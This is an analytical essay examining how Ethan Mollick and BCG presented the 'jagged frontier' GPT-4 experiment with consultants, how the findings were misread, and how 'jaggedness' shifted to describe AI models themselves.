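In his advice about brainstorming, Mollick wrote that AI can supply hundreds of ideas "that do not meaningfully repeat", but this describes one user's list. Across users, AI made the BCG consultants' ideas more alike. If the members of a team each follow his advice separately, the team may end up with less variety than any of them realizes.

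### From co-writing to delegating

In *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick assumed that a person would steer a chatbot message by message. In *On Working with Wizards*, he wrote that this was giving way to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. The user's role is reduced to prompting, waiting and verifying "if we can".

He proposed new habits to go with it. He wanted users to learn when to hand over a whole task, when to work back and forth with AI and when to leave it out. He also wanted them to get good at judging results, since they can no longer follow the process. Because perfect verification is becoming impossible, he advised them to accept "provisional trust", asking whether a result is useful enough for its purpose. For some tasks he thought it best to trust what the AI produced. This advice loosens the second rule considerably.

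*Management as AI superpower* gives a more exact test of when to delegate. Mollick names three quantities: the time a person would need to do the task (H), the time it takes to prompt the AI, wait and check the result (A), and the probability that the result is good enough (p). Someone who tries the AI once, and does the task personally if it fails, spends A + (1 − p)H on average. This saves pH − A compared with doing the task without AI, so delegating saves time on average when p is greater than A/H.

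Mollick's figures came from GDPval, an OpenAI study in which experts judged AI work against the work of other experts. The tasks took people seven hours on average, and checking the AI's version took one hour. GPT-5.2 tied or beat the human experts 72% of the time. He calculated an average saving of three hours. Since 0.72 × 7 is about five, his figure leaves about two hours per task, one for checking and roughly another for prompting and waiting.

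The calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure, but consultants missed the AI's errors on the business case. If the checker misses half of the 28% of results that aren't good enough, 14% of tasks go out with bad work, and the apparent saving rises by about an hour per task because nobody redoes that work. A tie or a win in GDPval also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since judges can prefer a well-written wrong one, as the BCG graders did.

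Mollick's evidence that management skills help people use AI comes from a four-day class where students, mostly executive MBAs, used it to build start-ups. Few had ever coded, but he estimated that they got ten times further than his students used to get in a semester. He thought they succeeded because they knew how to define a problem, say what they wanted and recognise a bad financial model or medical report. He may be right, but the class had no comparison group, and he was comparing experienced professionals who used AI with earlier students who didn't have it.

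Mollick soon withdrew a related prediction in *The Dot and the Swarm*. He had expected that people would have to design how groups of agents work together, much as they design a company. His main example of why this was wrong was OpenAI's use of thousands of agents to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours and did most of the organising, while OpenAI set the goals and changed direction once. In Mollick's revised view, managers still choose the goal and judge the result, but they no longer have to arrange the work.

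He also became more insistent about when people should refuse AI's help. He had written in 2025 that handing work to AI deprives people of a chance to build the judgement they need to evaluate it. In *Choosing to Stay Human*, from May 2026, he argued that staying human means choosing when and how to use AI. A Russian-language summary, xskill's *Choosing to Stay Human*, lists some of his evidence. Pupils with ChatGPT in a Turkish school did better on homework and worse on tests, while a personalised AI tutor raised results by 0.15 standard deviations on a five-month Python course in Taipei. He also cited both halves of the BCG result.

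In October 2026 Mollick published *Co-Existence*, a book about AI that is sometimes better than its user. The book still centres on the frontier and the first rule. According to its website, nobody can give readers a map for their own work, so they have to learn to draw one. Mollick also kept the fourth rule, writing in a post that it had been "literally true at every moment since". He added the conjurer, who summons agents, assigns them work and evaluates the results, to the centaur and the cyborg. In the same post he explained that centaurs and cyborgs stay in the loop, but a person can be in only so many loops at once. He called conjuring the most powerful way to use AI and warned that users lose control over what exactly the AI is doing.

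Like the self-automator in the BCG follow-up, the conjurer hands over the choice of steps as well as the work. Mollick would defend this by saying that agents in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 was, and that a conjurer evaluates the result. The first point is clearly true, but the second depends on the task. One reader, Arnold (2026), sorted her own work in education into the three types in *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers (with a 4th c added)*. She reads interview data herself before any AI processes it, but she counts her weekly circulars as conjurer work. Google's NotebookLM turns them into a short audio briefing, which she evaluates. She can tell whether the briefing is clear and useful, but she would have to read the circulars to find out what it missed.

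## How did Mollick's telling shape what the public took from the study?

Mollick has a large audience, though likes and bestseller lists measure it only roughly. *Co-Intelligence* was a New York Times bestseller. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter post of 9 November, Mollick (2026) thanked readers for putting *Co-Existence* on the same list two weeks in a row. Six of his posts from March to June 2026 drew between 859 and 2,218 likes each. His readership is larger than those counts, since most people who read a newsletter never like the post.

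Practitioners have praised the books. The technical writer behind I'd Rather Be Writing called the centaur and cyborg metaphors "spot on" and added that some tasks that had seemed out of bounds for AI could be approached in several stages. Arnold, who was applying *Co-Existence* to her own job rather than reviewing it, called it "a brilliant text". Both were judging whether the ideas fitted their own work. That is a fair test of a guidebook, but it provides little evidence about whether Mollick described the experiment correctly.

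According to the website for *Co-Existence*, Mollick's research on the jagged frontier "has shaped how companies, schools, and policymakers think about the technology". That is a publisher's claim, and his influence is hard to separate from other people's, because Harvard Business School also publicised the study and BCG published its own account of the data within days of his post.

### BCG's account of the same data

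*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) presented the results to business leaders on 21 September 2023. All four authors were from BCG, and three had also co-written the working paper. On 6 October they published a commentary in Fortune, *Why collaboration with generative AI is so tricky*.

| | Mollick's post | BCG's article |
|---|---|---|
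| First results | 12.2% more tasks, 25.1% faster, 40% higher quality | About 90% of people improved, 40% higher performance |
| Business case | 84% right without AI, "60-70%" with it | 23% worse with AI |
| Training and the business case | Not mentioned | Trained consultants did "considerably worse" |
| Gain for the top half on the shoe exercise | "Less" than the bottom half's 43% | 17% |
| Advice | Work as a centaur or a cyborg | Leave good AI output largely alone and work on what AI does badly |

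Mollick and BCG both put the gains first, but BCG gave the loss much more prominence, including it in the title, the opening paragraph and the metaphor of a "double-edged sword". BCG's figure for the loss, 23%, is the 19-point drop in accuracy divided by the unaided group's accuracy.

BCG was also more forthcoming than Mollick about training. Consultants in the overview group got about 30 minutes of it, which for the business case included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a caution against relying on it heavily for such problems. BCG wrote that they still did "considerably worse" than consultants who had received no training, and wondered whether the training had made them overconfident. The phrase overstates a difference that misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But BCG did report that a short course and an explicit warning had failed to protect people, which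 Mollick left out of his post.

Mollick and BCG gave nearly opposite advice. Mollick wanted people to stay involved in the work, as centaurs or cyborgs. BCG told them to treat the output as "a plausible final draft" on tasks that AI has mastered, check it against the firm's rules and otherwise leave it mostly unchanged. BCG based this advice on the retainment data, which measured how much of GPT-4's draft each consultant kept. It reported that consultants fell about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking for every 10% that their answers departed from the draft.

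BCG's advice fits the shoe exercise better than Mollick's does, but it is dangerous if a user misjudges the type of task. Leaving GPT-4's output alone on the business case meant recommending the wrong brand. To address this, BCG advised companies to set up a "generative AI lab" to keep testing what the tools can do. That would make employers responsible for finding the frontier, a job Mollick gave to individual users. A company can at least compare AI's answers with known correct ones, which a consultant with an hour to finish a case can't do.

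BCG's main psychological claim is weaker. It wrote that people "seem to mistrust" AI where it can help most and trust it too much where it fails. The claim about excessive trust is reasonable. But the evidence for mistrust seems to be that some people edited GPT-4's text, and they could just as easily have done that out of diligence or personal taste as out of suspicion. Most consultants on the shoe exercise copied heavily, which does not suggest mistrust.

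### Misreadings and where they came from

Small differences between Mollick's account and BCG's help show which one a later writer relied on. Tech Newsday's *BCG calls generative AI double-edged sword* (2023) used BCG's metaphor and its 40% figure. IADS's *How people create (and destroy) value thanks to AI* (2023), from a trade association for department stores, repeated the 40% and the 23%. Stride was summarising Mollick and kept his order, with the gains first, then the levelling of skills, then the frontier and falling asleep at the wheel. These few examples can't show whose account reached more people, but they do show that the findings also spread without Mollick.

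The most consequential misreading generalizes from one trick case to a whole category of work. BCG described "business problem solving" as outside GPT-4's frontier and creative work as inside it. Tech Newsday then reported that AI was less effective for tasks requiring critical thinking and problem-solving. The experiment doesn't support that division. The shoe exercise included analytical questions, such as how to segment the footwear market, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the published article, reports large gains on those too. The researchers deliberately designed the business case so that GPT-4 would do badly on it, as BCG explained in a sidebar on its methods.

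Anyone who remembers the study as "AI is good at creativity and bad at analysis" has missed the idea of jaggedness. This error did not come from Mollick. He told readers that the team had picked the case to mislead GPT-4, and his pairing of a sonnet with a 50-word poem shows that AI's ability can differ even between two writing tasks.

He bears more responsibility for the belief that the same consultants did well on 18 tasks and then failed a nineteenth. His remark that many of them got both kinds of task right implies that the same people did both. The abstract of the published article can mislead readers in the same way, since it uses "subjects using AI" for both the 18 tasks and the business case without mentioning that they were different people. BCG wrote plainly that a separate group completed each set of tasks. The mistake matters because it suggests that success on the shoe questions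 lulled people into trusting GPT-4 on the case, which may happen in ordinary work but could not have happened in this experiment.

Stride introduced a different error by writing that "lower/more junior performers" got the biggest boost. The researchers had split consultants by baseline score, not by seniority. A manager who read Stride's version might conclude that AI helps new recruits most, which the comparison was not designed to test.

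Mollick and BCG both took the 40% quality gain from the working paper, and it was the correct figure in 2023. The published article later lowered it to about 32%, so repeating 40% now is out of date, though it doesn't misread either account. Tech Newsday slightly misstated the figure's meaning when it wrote that participants "improved their performance by an average of 40%". The figure compares people who had GPT-4 with people who didn't, and does not measure how much anyone improved on their own earlier work.

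A set of teaching slides, *Impact of Generative AI*, presents an old result as current. It lists BCG's article among its sources and says that generative AI "may hinder performance in complex problem-solving". In the experiment, GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023 did hinder people on one such problem. BCG predicted that AI would probably soon be able to do tasks it was then unsuited to, and Mollick made the same expectation one of his four rules, so neither encouraged readers to treat the result as permanent. However, Mollick still cited both halves of the result in May 2026, when the model in the experiment was more than three years old.

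### From a finding about people to a description of models

The published article defines the frontier by whether people do a task better or worse with AI. The public now usually uses "jagged" to describe the models themselves rather than how people perform with them.

Mollick helped bring this about. In his first post, he had already used a fortress wall to mark what AI could do alone. In July 2024, Willison (2024) quoted him on "the jagged frontier of AI capability". Three weeks later Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, posted about "jagged intelligence" on X. He introduced it as the word "I came up with" for the fact that the best language models can solve complex mathematical problems but fail at very easy ones. His example was a model that couldn't tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger.

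O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reconstructed the exchange that followed. Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the working paper. Twenty minutes later, Karpathy answered, "I'm really doubting myself now maybe I had come across it". O'Toole concluded that the paper had probably inspired him. This is plausible, since the working paper had been public for ten months, but Karpathy only said "maybe". He could have picked up the adjective second-hand or arrived at it alone, since "jagged" is a natural word for an uneven edge. The exchange rules out Karpathy as the first to use the idea in print, but it does not establish whether he borrowed it.

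In a 2025 post that the published article quotes, Karpathy attributed the unevenness to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a training method in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and learns from the ones it gets right. He wrote that models "spike" in ability near such problems, so the same system can be a "genius polymath" and a confused schoolchild. His theory is about how companies train models, and the BCG experiment provides no evidence on that.

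Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, used "artificial jagged intelligence" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman to describe a phase in which AI improves dramatically but still makes mistakes in arithmetic or in counting the Rs in "strawberry". In the published article, Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote both men as evidence that industry leaders have acknowledged AI as a jagged technology. Both men do acknowledge this, but in a different sense from the article's, which concerns whether a person works better with AI or without it.

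Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, took the model-centred version furthest in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, where she gave several reasons to expect the unevenness to last. Some tasks are easy to check and therefore easy to train on, while others, such as business strategy, are not. A codebase fits into a prompt, but the knowledge of whom to ask about a university's out-of-date finance documents doesn't. Some settings contain opponents who are trying to make the AI fail, and some work is partly physical. She argued that people should therefore pay attention to the order in which abilities arrive, instead of assuming that AI will soon do everything. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) contrasted AI with people, in whom one skill often predicts similar skills.

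As a result, the word became more useful for forecasting but no longer conveyed the experiment's most practical warning. The best-known examples of jagged intelligence are failures that anyone can spot, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry" or misjudging which of two numbers is larger. The wrong answer on the Kleding case, however, was dangerous because it looked right. Someone who learned about jaggedness from the well-known examples may expect AI's mistakes to be silly and not look for plausible ones.

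### Who gets the credit?

Mollick often receives sole credit for the term "jagged frontier". In November 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol introduced *Ethan Mollick on AI*, a recorded conversation between the two (Topol and Mollick 2026), by crediting Mollick alone with the phrase and adding that everyone now uses it. An interviewer for Sana Labs told Mollick that he had coined it. Toner more carefully traced it to Mollick "in a study that he co-authored".

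Mollick himself has shared the credit with his co-authors. He told the Sana interviewer that it was "my co-authors and I too", and in his December 2025 One Useful Thing post *The Shape of AI*, he wrote that "my co-authors and I invented a term".

The record supports Mollick's version over Topol's. The author contributions in the published article list Dell'Acqua and Lakhani as leading the framing, analysis and write-up, and Mollick, Lifshitz and Kellogg as contributing to the framing. They don't show who first said "jagged frontier", and it could have been Mollick. The phrase is missing from the pre-registered plan, so it is an interpretation the authors added later, not a hypothesis they set out to test.

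People seem to credit whoever explains an idea best. Arnold's title refers to Mollick's centaurs and cyborgs, although both words are older than the study. Mollick made these ideas popular, and the conjurer seems to be his own addition. But crediting him with the whole study hides the people who ran it. It also hides BCG's part, which readers need to know about when they judge the results.

### Jagged AGI

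Mollick has since applied the word "jagged" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In April 2025, he suggested that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were "a form of 'Jagged AGI'" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that experts often had to find out where they failed.

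The main objection to relying so heavily on jaggedness is that it may stop mattering. The writer Tomas Pueyo made this case in a drawing that spread widely on X. In his account, human ability stays roughly fixed while AI improves at everything, so even AI's weakest abilities will eventually pass the human level. An AI could remain much worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics and still be better than any person at both.

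In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick gave two replies. He said some gaps might not close, and gave the example of memory, where models still did not permanently learn from new tasks and had barely improved. He also said a small gap can hold up a whole job. In one study, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical research. The work took two days instead of an estimated twelve work-years, and the AI was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases.

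The second reply explains well why AI that excels at most of a job may not replace the worker. It is a less convincing reason to expect jaggedness to persist, because companies can quickly close gaps such as an inability to send email. Mollick conceded this in the same post, writing that AI labs would find such bottlenecks and remove them in sudden lurches.

By Mollick's account of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, several had already gone. He asked it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about parks and water projects before bidding opened. It read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issue and asked permission to send public-records requests. Mollick, who evaluates business plans for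 a living, said he would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students after a semester.

Mollick concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, which he defined as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He wrote that the remaining jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made it harder to describe.

His clearest example was a website that recreated the poet W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course. Mollick and other AI models found no major errors in it, but Fable's first version was joyless, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Fable wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but noticed none on its own. The business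 had different gaps. Fable assumed that some of the infrastructure would be easy to set up, and Mollick stopped before learning whether it could run the company because he worried about taking customers' money and giving them too little in return.

This is very different from the list published only weeks earlier on the *Co-Existence* website, where the tasks outside the frontier include counting objects in a picture and knowing when to say "I don't know". Poor taste is harder to establish than those failures, which a researcher can count, and Mollick admitted that he sometimes couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the AI, in his instructions or in a difference of preference. He may be right that the best models now fall short in judgement, but the evidence is one expert's reaction to a handful of projects. His trials also can't show whether other people, with less practice and less time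 to check, do better work with the model than without it, which is what the BCG team set out to measure.
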